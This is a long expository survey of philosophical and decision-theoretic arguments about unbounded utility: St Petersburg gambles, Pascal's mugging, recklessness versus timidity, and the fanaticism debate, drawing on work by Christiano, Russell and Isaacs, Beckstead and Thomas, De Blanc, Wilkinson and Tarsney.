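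The argument begins with recklessness, which is the preference for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough finite good over any sure finite good. An expected-value agent is reckless exactly when the value of finite payoffs has no upper limit. Agents that weigh risks in some other way can also be reckless, and the argument applies to those that are.

For any payoff x₀, a reckless agent must prefer a 1/2 chance of some larger payoff x₁ to getting x₀ for sure. It must also prefer a 1/4 chance of some payoff x₂ to x₁ for sure, and a 1/8 chance of some x₃ to x₂ for sure. This continues in an endless sequence, where the agent prefers a 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ to xₙ₋₁ for sure. For an agent that ranks gambles by expected years of life, the sequence could begin with 1, 3, 13 and 105 years, since half of 3 is more than 1, a quarter of 13 is more than 3, and an eighth of 105 is more than 13.

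The generalised St Petersburg gamble, G, pays x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, x₃ with probability 1/8, and so on. A simpler prospect pays x₃ whenever G does and nothing otherwise. G does at least as well in every case, so by statewise dominance it is at least as good. The agent prefers the simpler prospect, a 1/8 chance of x₃, to x₂ for sure, so by transitivity G is better than x₂. The same reasoning with x₂ in place of x₃ shows that G is better than x₁, with x₄ that it is better than x₃, and so on, so G is better than each of its possible outcomes.

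This conflicts with a principle that Beckstead and Thomas call prospect-outcome dominance, which says that if one prospect is strictly better than each possible outcome of a second, it is strictly better than the second. If G is both prospects, the principle implies that G is strictly better than itself, which is impossible.

The conflict is easier to see with two copies of G that use different coins. Whatever prize the second copy yields, the agent would trade it for a play of the first. But before either is played, the agent has no reason to prefer the first copy, because both offer the same prizes with the same probabilities.

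A reckless agent must therefore violate prospect-outcome dominance, statewise dominance or transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas find both dominance principles compelling, especially statewise dominance, and consider the conflict a serious objection to recklessness. The objection isn't decisive, because an agent with transitive preferences must be either reckless or timid, and timidity has problems too.

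### Christiano's two impossibility proofs

Paul Christiano reaches similar conclusions with even fewer assumptions in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*. His first proof applies to any agent with preferences between prospects. It doesn't assume that a utility function represents those preferences, or even that they are complete or transitive. It uses three assumptions.

The first is that if the agent prefers A to B, it doesn't also prefer B to A. The second, which Christiano calls unbounded utilities, is that there is a baseline outcome and an endless sequence of better outcomes, and the agent likes each outcome in the sequence less than a 50% chance of the next one and a 50% chance of the baseline. Each outcome is, in that sense, more than twice as good as the one before. The third is a dominance principle for mixtures. Making every part of a mixture better without changing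 the probabilities makes the whole mixture better, even if there are infinitely many parts.

The proof doesn't need numbers, but it is easier to follow if we label the baseline 0 and the other outcomes 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. We take the gamble in the first two columns below and replace each outcome with the coin toss beside it.

| Probability | Outcome | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | an even chance of 0 or 1 |
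| 1/4 | 1 | an even chance of 0 or 3 |
| 1/8 | 3 | an even chance of 0 or 9 |
| 1/16 | 9 | an even chance of 0 or 27 |
| … | … | … |

Every replacement is an improvement, so by the dominance principle the new gamble is better than the old one. But the new gamble gives outcome 1 a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, outcome 3 a probability of 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, outcome 9 a probability of 1/16, and so on, which leaves 1/2 for outcome 0. These are the same probabilities as in the old gamble, so the agent prefers the gamble to itself, which contradicts the first assumption.

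An agent might give up this dominance principle and say that two infinitely good gambles can't be compared. Christiano finds that unsatisfying, because such an agent would not care about an extra dollar in every possible world once its expectation was infinite. His second proof shows that giving up the principle isn't enough if outcomes can also be arbitrarily bad.

The second proof needs only a weaker principle, which compares a mixture with a single outcome. If every part of a mixture is at least as good as some outcome, then the mixture is at least as good as that outcome. Likewise, if every part is at most as good, then so is the mixture. In a later version of the proof, Christiano considers a gamble whose outcomes, in numbers, would be worth

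1, −2, 7, −14, 31, −62, …

with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32, 1/64 and so on. Each outcome is twice as probable as the next.

We can pair the outcomes from the start, matching 1 with −2, 7 with −14, 31 with −62, and so on. Within each pair, the good outcome is twice as probable as the bad one and half as large. The first pair averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2) = 0, and all the other pairs also average 0. The gamble is a mixture of prospects that are each exactly as good as 0, so it can't be better than 0.

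We can now set aside the first outcome, which is worth 1, and pair up the rest: −2 with 7, −14 with 31, −62 with 127, and so on. In each pair the bad outcome is twice as probable as the good one, so the first pair averages 2/3 × (−2) + 1/3 × 7 = 1, the second averages 2/3 × (−14) + 1/3 × 31 = 1, and so do all the others. The gamble is therefore a mixture of parts that are each exactly as good as 1, so it can't be worse than 1.

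By transitivity, 0 is then at least as good as 1, which is false. The numbers are again only labels. The proof requires one outcome that is better than another, here 1 and 0. It also requires that for any good outcome, there is one so bad that a 1/3 risk of it outweighs a 2/3 chance of the good one, and that for any bad outcome, there is one so good that a 1/3 chance of it more than makes up for a 2/3 risk of the bad one. Total welfare meets these conditions if there is no limit to how many happy or miserable people there could be.

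Neither proof assumes that values are real numbers, so replacing the reals with hyperreals doesn't block either proof. Christiano notes that adding hyperreal outcomes only makes consistency harder, since the agent has more prospects to rank. The simplest way to avoid both results is to deny that utility is unbounded, which is also the standard reply to the St Petersburg game. But as he says, unboundedness describes what the agent prefers, and it isn't obvious that an agent is entitled to reject its own preferences because they are inconvenient.

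### Which gambles the principles should cover

Both proofs depend on gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. Several commenters on Christiano's argument proposed excluding the gambles that cause the trouble. An agent could keep unbounded utilities if it always considered extreme outcomes improbable enough for expected utility to be finite. Finite mixtures of such prospects also have finite expected utilities, so combining finitely many of them would never produce an excluded gamble. Fishburn's axioms for unbounded utility similarly restrict the set of prospects.

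Christiano doubts that real beliefs satisfy the restriction. He thinks his own uncertainty about how many happy people there are already has the structure of the St Petersburg game. He is also unconvinced by the proposal to allow only prospects with finitely many outcomes. If someone might face infinitely many different decisions in life, each with finitely many possible results, their parents' choice of how to raise them affects all of those decisions. The parents' choice therefore has infinitely many possible results.

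His own, more drastic suggestion is that someone committed to unbounded utilities should stop describing uncertainty with probabilities and look for some other way to compare uncertain states of affairs. The proofs don't depend on this suggestion, which other commenters found a bleak prospect for decision theory.

Toby Ord would rather restrict the principles than the range of gambles. In his view, strange results in a case as paradoxical as the St Petersburg game count little against a theory, just as strange results when the number of people varies count little against a theory of population ethics, because every theory has them. Rules developed for finitely many possibilities may need adjusting when there are infinitely many. He is sympathetic to the principle behind these proofs, but notes that it directly implies that the St Petersburg gamble is better than itself, since an unplayed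 game is better than a played one, whatever the played one's result. He guesses that the principle should not apply to gambles that are better than all of their possible results.

Christiano replied that his second proof derives a contradiction, not just a strange result, and that giving up the weak principle it uses means abandoning something essential to maximising expected utility. He also said he had turned against unbounded utility before he had any proofs, after trying to estimate the value of things like faster technological progress and getting no coherent answers.

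Ord's restriction stops the derivations. But there is a good argument that the reasons for the principle still apply in the cases the restriction excludes, which makes the restriction harder to accept.

### Trading tickets and paying not to know

In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) describe Lin, who values money in proportion to its amount and owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game that pays dollars. A stranger offers Lin $100 plus a ticket for a second St Petersburg game, played with a different coin, in exchange for the first ticket. The trip to make the swap costs $50. Both tickets have the same prizes with the same probabilities, so Lin stands to gain $50 and sets off.

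On the stranger's doorstep she learns that the first heads in the second game came on the fourth toss, so that ticket is worth $16. Her own ticket, still unplayed, is worth more to her than any finite sum, including $116. She goes home with the ticket she started with and $50 less. Every possible result of the second game is finite, so she would have done the same whatever the result, and staying at home was certain to leave her $50 better off.

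If Lin foresaw this, she would stay where she is, but in another version her foresight leads her to lose money. This time the stranger will come to her, tell her how her game turned out, and offer to exchange her ticket for the second, still unplayed one if she pays $100. She can pay $50 to avoid the meeting. Lin realises that once she knows her result, she will want to trade, whatever it is. Meeting the stranger therefore amounts to getting the second ticket minus $100, which is worse than keeping her own ticket minus $50, so she pays the $50. She could keep both her ticket and all her money by hearing the result and refusing the trade, but she knows that she wouldn't refuse.

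If Lin learns the result of her own game, she prefers the other ticket whatever the result, and if she learns the result of the other game, she prefers her own ticket whatever the result. Her preferences after learning a result are therefore inconsistent with her preferences before.

Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle rules out this kind of mismatch when the agent could learn one of finitely many things. Russell and Isaacs extend it to endless lists. Their countable sure-thing principle concerns a list of mutually exclusive events, each with positive probability, one of which must happen. If B is at least as good as A given every event on the list, then B is at least as good as A overall, and if B is also strictly better given at least one of the events, it is strictly better overall. Applying the principle to the possible results of Lin's game implies that she should prefer the other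 ticket, but applying it to the results of the other game implies that she should prefer her own, and she can't prefer each ticket to the other.

The same idea extends the independence axiom to mixtures with infinitely many parts. Countable independence requires that if every part of one mixture is at least as good as the corresponding part of another, then the first mixture is at least as good as the second, and strictly better if some part with positive probability is strictly better. Christiano's dominance principle for mixtures is a special case. A St Petersburg gamble violates countable independence because it is both a mixture of its own prizes and a mixture of copies of itself. Each copy is better than the corresponding prize, so the gamble would have to be better than itself. This implication led Ord to suggest narrowing the principle.

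But Russell and Isaacs argue that the best reasons for the finite principles don't depend on finiteness. One is that new information shouldn't lead an agent to choose a plan that was certain to turn out worse than another available plan. Another is that an agent shouldn't pay to avoid free information. A third is that if a friend shares an agent's values and initial beliefs, then learns something but can't pass it on, the agent should follow the friend's advice about what to choose. Lin would reject the advice of a friend who had seen the result of the second game.

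None of these reasons depends on how many things there are to learn. Questions with no finite list of possible answers are also normal. For example, someone about to look out of the window has no finite list of everything that might be there, or of exactly how it might look.

Lin could resist the argument by settling on a plan at the start and sticking to it, even when she would rather depart from it. Russell and Isaacs regard this as giving up, since decision theory would then guide her only once. Some philosophers instead deny that rationality constrains sequences of choices over time, and treat Lin before and after the news like two players in a game who each act sensibly but do badly together. But anyone who takes this view must also give up the same argument for Savage's original principle, so the view provides no reason to accept the finite principle and reject the countable one.

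A third reply is that in some infinite decisions every available plan is worse than another available plan, so choosing a bad one doesn't show that someone is irrational. Lin's situation is different because staying at home with her ticket was a good plan, and no other available plan was certain to beat it.

The argument is strong, but it rules out preferences that seem reasonable. Russell and Isaacs discuss an example from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Methuselah says he would give up a sure dollar for any positive probability of extra life, however small, if the number of extra years were large enough. Provided that no finite lifespan is infinitely better for him than a dollar, someone can use these preferences to construct a St Petersburg gamble and put him in Lin's position. A bounded utility function would avoid that, but Vann McGee objects that it would also require people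 to trade a thousand years of happiness for a chocolate bar today, if the happiness started far enough in the future. Russell and Isaacs find Methuselah's preferences fine and the chocolate bar preferences weird, and say they are not sure what to think.

### Why no other kind of number fits

Russell and Isaacs argue that no system of values can describe Lin's preferences if those preferences are complete and respect dominance. Their conclusion covers number systems richer than the real numbers, including those that would give the St Petersburg game an infinite value because no real number is large enough for it.

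If the game has some value v, Lin should be indifferent between playing it and having for sure an outcome worth exactly v. That outcome could be an infinite amount of money, a priceless painting or true love.

If v is no greater than some finite amount of money, the outcome is worse than the game, because the game is better than every finite amount.

If an outcome's value v is greater than every finite amount, the outcome is better than the St Petersburg game. The game always pays a finite prize, so someone who keeps the outcome is certain to do better than someone who exchanges it for a ticket to the game.

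The outcome isn't exactly as good as the game in either case, so the game doesn't have the value v. The argument doesn't rely on v being a real number, so it applies equally to hyperreal numbers, to surreal numbers (a larger system that contains both the reals and infinite numbers), and to lists of numbers. For example, Ord gives the St Petersburg game an infinite hyperreal expectation, but a sure outcome with that value would be better than every prize in the game.

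The difficulty is also more than a lack of suitable outcomes. Lin values a one-in-six chance of a dollar at a sixth of a dollar, and no real coin is worth exactly that. But we can imagine one and add it to the list of outcomes without changing any of her other preferences. We can't do the same for the St Petersburg game, because no imaginary outcome could match its value and leave her other preferences unchanged.

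An agent could still rank the game against other options directly, without giving it a value. Russell and Isaacs accept that this part of their argument is a bigger problem for a certain kind of decision theory than for Lin. But ranking the game directly doesn't protect her from the $50 trip, because that story uses only her preferences between tickets and sums of money.

An agent can value one outcome infinitely more than another without running into the St Petersburg problem. Russell and Isaacs describe Maggie, who can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. She always chooses the option with the higher chance of the aquarium, however small the difference, and considers the park only to break ties. Relative to staying at home, the aquarium is infinitely better for her than the park, so no real-valued utility function represents her preferences. Yet they satisfy countable independence,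 and nobody can construct a St Petersburg gamble from them.

Countable independence rules out any endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to some fixed baseline. This includes sequences in which each prospect is infinitely better than the last. Russell has proved that the complete and transitive preferences that remain are exactly those that lexicographically ordered lists of bounded numbers can represent. An agent with a single bounded real-valued utility function has such preferences, but Lin does not, and she would not even if her utilities were hyperreal or surreal. Dropping real numbers therefore does not by itself solve the problem, which comes from value that grows without limit, whatever kind of number measures it.

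## Tiny probabilities of enormous value: Pascal's mugging and the recklessness problem

The St Petersburg game has infinitely many possible prizes, but an agent with unbounded utility can also run into trouble with a single finite prize, if the prize is large enough to make up for a tiny probability of winning it.

### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) is a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to reward him the next day. Pascal is an expected-value agent who values each happy day of life equally. The ten livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him.

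The mugger first offers money. Pascal thinks there might be a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting back ten times what is in the wallet, so the mugger offers 2,000 times as much. Pascal still refuses, because he doubts that the mugger has that much money. The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can produce any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has these powers and will use them to keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion.

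At that probability, a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days has an expected value of one day, which is what the wallet is worth to Pascal. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days, which has an expected value of 100 days. Handing over the wallet therefore has an expected net gain of 99 days, so Pascal does it. Unlike Pascal's wager, the deal involves nothing infinite.

Pascal could have answered as he did when the offer was money, by saying that a larger promise is less credible. This protects him only if the probability he gives to the promise being kept falls at least as fast as the promise grows, and under one well-known way of assigning probabilities it falls more slowly.

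### Simple hypotheses about huge numbers

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had named the problem two years earlier in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In his example, a stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless you hand over five dollars.

The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power 3 to the power 3 and so on, containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 is much larger again, but can be written with six symbols.

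Solomonoff induction is a formal version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. It bases the initial probability of a hypothesis on the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it, and each extra bit halves the probability. Suppose the stranger's story takes a million bits. Its probability is then about one in 10^301,030, but 3↑↑↑↑3 is so large that dividing it by 10^301,030 makes almost no difference. The stranger can also add another arrow, which lengthens the program by only a few bits and so lowers the probability modestly, while the number of victims grows by a vastly larger factor.

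Commenters on the post objected that the stranger might just as well kill the people if the agent does pay. Others replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. The agent could ignore the threat only if the two possibilities cancelled almost exactly. If refusing makes the killings more probable by even one part in 10^301,030, the expected number of deaths still far exceeds the number of people who have ever lived.

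Yudkowsky worried about an artificial agent built to reason this way. A person dismisses the stranger, but nothing in a program that strictly followed Solomonoff induction would make it do the same. He said he had no satisfactory solution.

An agent could deal with the stranger by committing in advance to ignore all threats. But the forum post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that Bostrom's mugger makes an offer instead of a threat, so the same policy wouldn't help Pascal.

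### De Blanc's theorems

An agent of this kind has a problem even if no mugger ever approaches it. De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) considers an agent that enters a number into an unknown environment, gets a number back, and has a utility for each number it might get. The environment could be any computable function (any rule that a program can carry out) that fits what the agent has seen so far. The agent gives each of these functions a positive probability, and the probabilities shrink no faster than some computable function. Simplicity-based probabilities meet this condition.

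De Blanc proves that, for a computable utility function, the expected utility of an untried input converges if and only if the function is bounded.

The proof starts with a list of all the programs that might describe the environment. Let B(x) be the largest output that any of the first x programs gives for the chosen input. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often, including one that gives, for each x, an output with enough utility to offset the improbability of the x-th program. So for infinitely many programs, utility times probability is greater than 1 in absolute value, and a sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

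De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to agents that interact with an environment repeatedly. Such an agent can't use expected utility to choose between any two policies if its probabilities are like Solomonoff's and its utility function is unbounded, computable and perception-determined (dependent only on what the agent perceives).

Each condition suggests a way to avoid the problem. If an agent cares about more than its own perceptions, such as the welfare of people it will never meet, the later theorem does not apply, though the agent's expected utilities might still fail to converge. An uncomputable utility function can be unbounded and grow slowly enough for the sum to converge, but no program could calculate it. The agent could also rule out some computable environments from the start, but it could then never learn that it was in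 one of them. De Blanc suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution.

### A penalty on vast influence

According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed changing the probabilities instead. If one person decides the fate of N others, then only about one person in N can be in that position. An agent should therefore divide the probability of any story that puts it in that position by about N, an adjustment known as a leverage penalty.

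The penalty grows exactly as fast as the stakes, so adding arrows to the number no longer helps the mugger. With N lives at stake and a probability of at most 1/N, the expected number of lives is at most one, and the improbability of the magic powers reduces it much further.

Yudkowsky's main objection to the penalty is that no evidence could overcome it. Suppose the stranger tears open the sky and shows the agent the machinery behind it. The probability that the agent is hallucinating is small, but it is vastly larger than one in 3↑↑↑↑3. So whatever the agent saw, it would go on believing that it was hallucinating, even if the stranger's story were true.

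The penalty also applies most naturally to influence over other people, but Bostrom's mugger offers happy days to Pascal himself. To block that offer, one must also argue that a single day is equally unlikely to determine how quadrillions of later days go.

In his original post, Yudkowsky considers another penalty, on hypotheses that would take a lot of computing time or memory to simulate. This solves the problem, but he doubts that hypotheses that need more of either are less likely to be true. An agent that applied the penalty might conclude that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop would take less memory to simulate than real galaxies.

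### Fifty thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas give a version of the problem in which the probabilities are known, so a better rule for assigning probabilities would not fully remove it.

A dying person receives a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. This looks like a very good trade, so the person accepts. The devil then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and continues in the same way. Each trade multiplies the number of years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with probability 0.999^50,000, which is less than one in 10²¹. The ticket doesn't work, and the person dies that night.

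Each trade seems to be an improvement, but the last ticket seems much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of the value of prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features. In their definitions, a prospect that gives a payoff with probability p gives nothing otherwise.

A theory is reckless if, for any finite payoff x and any positive probability p, there is a finite payoff y such that getting y with probability p is better than getting x for sure.

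The definition of timidity depends on a standard for when two probabilities count as close, such as differing by no more than 0.1 per cent. A theory is timid if, however strict the standard, there are a finite payoff x and two close positive probabilities p and q, with p larger, such that probability p of x is no worse than probability q of any finite payoff, however large.

A theory is non-transitive if, for some prospects A, B and C, it ranks A above B and B above C, but does not rank A above C.

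To see that one of these must hold, suppose that a theory is neither timid nor non-transitive. Because it isn't timid, a large enough payoff can always make up for a slight drop in probability, under some fixed standard of what counts as slight. We can then start with any sure payoff and lower its probability in slight steps to any small target, each time raising the payoff enough to make the new prospect better than the last. This takes a finite number of steps, so by transitivity the final prospect is better than the sure payoff, and the theory is reckless.

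The steps can't keep approaching a positive probability without reaching it. Under any standard of closeness, the probabilities in some interval around a positive probability all count as close to it, so once the steps enter that interval, one step reaches the probability and the next goes below it.

The same trilemma applies to bad outcomes. A negatively reckless agent would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid an arbitrarily small risk of suffering for sufficiently many more years. A negatively timid agent would sometimes refuse a slightly higher probability of suffering even if the suffering would be enormously shorter.

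Expected-value theories are reckless exactly when the value of finite payoffs has no upper limit. Let v(x) be the value of a good payoff x, where getting nothing has value 0. The expected value of getting y with probability p, and nothing otherwise, is p × v(y). If value has no upper limit, then for any probability p above 0, some payoff y has a value greater than v(x)/p, so a chance p of y is better than x for sure. Conversely, suppose the theory is reckless. Then for any number n, there is a payoff y such that a 1/n chance of y is better than x for sure. This means v(y)/n is greater than v(x), so y is more than n times as valuable as x. Since n can be any number, value has no upper limit.

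As with Menger's larger prizes, ordinary risk aversion doesn't change this. Suppose an agent's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its years of life, and a gamble gives it a one-in-a-million chance of more than 10^2,000,000 years and one year otherwise. The agent still prefers the gamble to a hundred years for sure. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory replaces the probability p with a weight that can be much smaller, but if the weight stays above zero and utility is unbounded, a large enough payoff still makes the gamble preferable.

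Beckstead and Thomas find all three options deeply unpalatable. They don't favour giving up transitivity, though they think their argument could reasonably make someone more confident in rejecting it. Timidity also has serious drawbacks, including extreme caution in some gambles that look ordinary.

An agent that rejects recklessness may still be reckless if it is unsure which theory of value is correct. Suppose it gives a 99.9 per cent probability to a theory on which value is bounded and 0.1 per cent to one on which every extra happy life adds the same amount. Suppose it also maximises expected utility and prefers A to B whenever both theories rank A at least as high and one ranks it higher. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, its utility function must be a sum of the two theories' utility functions, each multiplied by a positive number. The second theory's utility function is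 unbounded, so the sum is too. An agent can avoid this by following only the theory it finds most probable, but it would then ignore every other theory, even when the most probable one is indifferent between two options.

### From recklessness to infinite payoffs

Recklessness concerns only finite payoffs, but it also affects how an agent treats infinite ones. Beckstead and Thomas call an agent infinity-obsessed if it prefers any positive probability of an infinite payoff to any finite payoff for sure. They derive infinity obsession from recklessness, transitivity, statewise dominance and the premise that an infinite payoff is better than a finite one.

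Let C be any guaranteed finite payoff, and let p be any positive probability. By recklessness, there is a finite payoff y such that a gamble B that yields y with probability p is better than C. Let A be a gamble that yields an infinite payoff in exactly the cases where B yields y. A's outcome is at least as good as B's in every case, so by statewise dominance A is at least as good as B overall. By transitivity, A is better than C.

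Someone who dislikes Pascal's wager therefore can't avoid its conclusion by being reckless only about finite payoffs. The argument also isn't open to the objection that a coin toss for salvation would be as good as certain salvation, because it doesn't use the arithmetic of ∞.

With one more premise, the agent prefers any increase in the probability of an infinite payoff to any finite good. The premise is that if A is at least as good as B given that some event happens, and better given that it doesn't, then A is better overall. Suppose A gives a slightly higher chance of an infinite payoff than B, but B gives a very good finite payoff otherwise and A gives nothing. We can assume that A gives the infinite payoff whenever B does, so they are equally good in those cases. If B doesn't give it, A still might, and the agent prefers that chance to B's finite payoff, so A is better overall.

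In one of their examples, a future civilisation has reached the limits of technology and is almost certain that infinite value is impossible. It can build a utopia or spend its resources looking for a way to achieve infinite value anyway. An infinity-obsessed civilisation would probably keep searching even as it grew more confident that it would find nothing, and would stop only if it became completely certain.

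Infinity obsession might make less difference to what people should do now. A flourishing civilisation is more likely to find any route to infinite value, so protecting the long-term future could be the best policy either way. But the reasons would be strange. For example, the main reason not to smoke would be that living longer gives someone more time to receive an infinite benefit, and the awfulness of lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

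### Distant galaxies and ancient Egypt

The best-known arguments for recklessness are meant to show that agents who reject it must let irrelevant facts affect their choices. Suppose a timid agent would not lower its chance of creating 1,000 happy lives from 50.1 to 50 per cent, however many more lives it could create as a result. Beckstead and Thomas construct a case like the one below, where X and Y are the agent's options and the distant galaxy is beyond its influence. The numbers refer to happy lives.

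| | Probability 50% | Probability 0.1% | Probability 49.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1,000,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Distant galaxy | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| X and the galaxy | 1,000,001,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Y and the galaxy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

X is 500 times as likely as Y to create lives and would create a million times as many, so it is clearly better. But if the agent considers the whole world, Y gives a 50.1 per cent chance of 1,000 lives and X a 50 per cent chance of about a billion. The timid agent therefore doesn't prefer X, and the only reason is what might be happening in a galaxy it can't affect.

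Separability is the principle that adding the same unaffected background to two options never changes their ranking. Separability and stochastic dominance together rule out cases like this one, so an agent that has transitive preferences and accepts both principles must be reckless.

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson places the background lives in ancient Egypt and calls recklessness "fanaticism". "Egyptology" comes from an old objection to the view that a world's value is the average welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. On that view, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which seems absurd.

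### Russell's contradiction

Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, shows that this argument proves too much, because separability and stochastic dominance contradict each other if only the number of happy lives matters.

His proof uses a St Petersburg game W whose prizes are 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives. One extra coin toss determines the outcomes of two other prospects, X and Y. In the table, w is the number of lives that W produces.

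| | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2w − 1 |
| Y | 2w − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2w | 2w |
| Two copies of W | 2w | 2w |

X gives 1 life with probability 1/2, 3 lives with probability 1/4, 7 lives with probability 1/8 and so on. W gives one more life than X at each of these probabilities, so W is better than X by stochastic dominance. W is better than Y for the same reason.

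Suppose that one prospect plays out nearby and another in a distant galaxy. W is better than X, so by separability two copies of W are better than X with W. W is also better than Y, so X with W is better than X with Y. Two copies of W are therefore better than X with Y. But the table shows that both pairs produce the same number of lives whatever happens.

Russell keeps stochastic dominance and concludes that either separability is false or the number of lives is not all that matters. Someone could keep separability by holding that each galaxy can contain only a limited amount of value. An agent could then add a bounded utility for the nearby region to a bounded utility for the distant one. The background would never affect its ranking, but its total utility would be bounded, so it wouldn't be reckless. Under modest further assumptions, Russell proves that separability and stochastic dominance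 together rule out recklessness.

He also examines an earlier argument of Wilkinson's that uses the history of the ancient Indus Valley. Archaeologists know less about the valley than about Egypt, so an agent may be very unsure how much good or bad happened there. Suppose the agent can choose between 1 unit of value for sure and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a huge value V, and doesn't prefer the gamble.

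The agent then considers the total value of its own choice and the valley's history. For any given total, the sure unit makes the difference only if the valley falls short of that total by 1 unit or less. The gamble has a one in a thousand chance of making the difference if the valley falls short by V or less. If V is large enough and the agent's uncertainty is spread widely enough, a shortfall of V or less is always more than a thousand times as probable as a shortfall of 1 or less. The gamble then gives a better chance of reaching every total, so by stochastic dominance the agent must prefer it.

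The agent could spend years researching exactly how much value the valley contained. Whatever it found, it would then be adding a known amount to both options, which presumably makes no difference, so it would go back to not preferring the gamble. Wilkinson thinks it absurd for an agent to prefer the gamble when it already knows that learning more would remove the preference.

The argument relies on a principle Russell calls negative reflection, which says that if one option isn't better than another whatever the answer to some question, then it isn't better before the question is answered. This principle is incompatible with recklessness, as a variant of Lin's choice between two St Petersburg tickets shows. If every prize in the second game is one unit larger, the second game is better by stochastic dominance. But whatever the result of the second game, Lin would prefer the first game still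 unplayed, so by negative reflection the second game is not better. The same proof works with the generalised St Petersburg gamble that can be constructed from reckless preferences.

Another drawback of negative reflection is that, together with stochastic dominance, it rules out incomparable outcomes. Suppose a person can't rank a hike against a show, even if the hike comes with a free sticker. One prospect gives the hike and sticker if a coin lands heads and the show if it lands tails. Another gives the show on heads and the hike without a sticker on tails. The first is better by stochastic dominance, because it offers the same chances of a hike and a show, plus a chance of a sticker. But however the coin lands, the person can't rank what the two prospects give, so negative reflection implies that the first is not better.

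Weaker principles still lead to recklessness. Suppose an agent accepts the sure-thing principle when there are finitely many things it could learn, and also ignores any background whose value it already knows. Russell proves that, given some assumptions about how gains and losses can offset each other, this agent must be reckless about good outcomes, bad ones or both.

He illustrates this with the utility function U(n) = −2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of happy lives. Each extra life adds less than the one before, and utility never rises above 0, so the agent isn't reckless about good outcomes. Adding k known lives to every outcome multiplies every utility by 2⁻ᵏ, which leaves the ranking of prospects unchanged. But if we count unhappy lives as negative numbers, ten of them have a utility of −1,024 and a hundred have a utility of about −10³⁰. Utility has no lower limit, so the agent would accept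 any sure loss to avoid a tiny risk of a large enough disaster.

Russell doesn't say whether recklessness is true. The general principles count against it, while restricted versions of them support it, and he finds it hard to justify the restrictions without also justifying the general principles. Recklessness therefore loses much of the support it seemed to get from being the simple and systematic view.

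### Wilkinson's reply

In his later paper, Wilkinson accepts that the original Egyptology argument fails and looks for a weaker principle with its own justification. One candidate applies separability only when the background has finitely many possible outcomes. This avoids the contradiction, but it would still let our choices depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played the St Petersburg game.

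He prefers to restrict separability to backgrounds that are statistically independent of the options, meaning that the options' outcomes give no information about the background. This removes Russell's contradiction, because the same coins determine W, X and Y. It also removes the galaxy example, because the lives there exist in exactly the cases where X succeeds.

The reasoning about the Indus Valley still applies, because the valley's history is independent of the gamble. Uncertainty about the background makes the gamble better by stochastic dominance. The restricted principle then implies that the gamble is also better without the background. This argument for recklessness doesn't need negative reflection.

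To justify the restriction, Wilkinson weakens the sure-thing principle. The weaker principle covers cases where, whatever the agent learns about the background, it faces the same two options with some constant value added to every outcome of both. If the first option is better whatever the agent learns, it is better overall. An agent can accept this without accepting the version that causes trouble for St Petersburg games, because learning the result of one game turns it into a fixed prize, which changes the choice. The weaker principle seems reasonable if the differences between outcomes matter more than their absolute values.

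Russell's proofs don't refute this defence of recklessness, and Wilkinson knows of no contradiction in it. But the defence assumes that adding a constant value to every outcome never matters. A defender of bounded utility can reject this assumption, since an extra benefit may count for less in a world that is already very good.

The restricted principle also has much stronger consequences than recklessness. Wilkinson notes that, combined with stochastic dominance, it implies almost every verdict of expected value theory. An agent that accepts it can't be cautious even in everyday gambles. For example, it must prefer a 51 per cent chance of saving 200 lives to saving 100 for sure. Someone who thinks caution is reasonable here has grounds to doubt the principle, even if it sounds natural when the background is what happened in ancient history.

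### Between recklessness and its opposite

*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) defends a view that it argues the debate has overlooked. On this view, rationality requires neither reckless preferences, as some people think, nor a preference for some sure goods over a small enough chance of anything better, as others think.

He first argues against requiring the opposite of recklessness. In practice, people rarely choose between a sure thing and a tiny chance of success. For example, a voter's candidate already has a moderate chance of winning, and voting raises it very slightly. Staying at home to watch television gives the voter a small benefit whoever wins. Someone who objects to reckless reasoning should therefore prefer a large enough sure benefit to a small enough shift in probability, whatever the initial probabilities.

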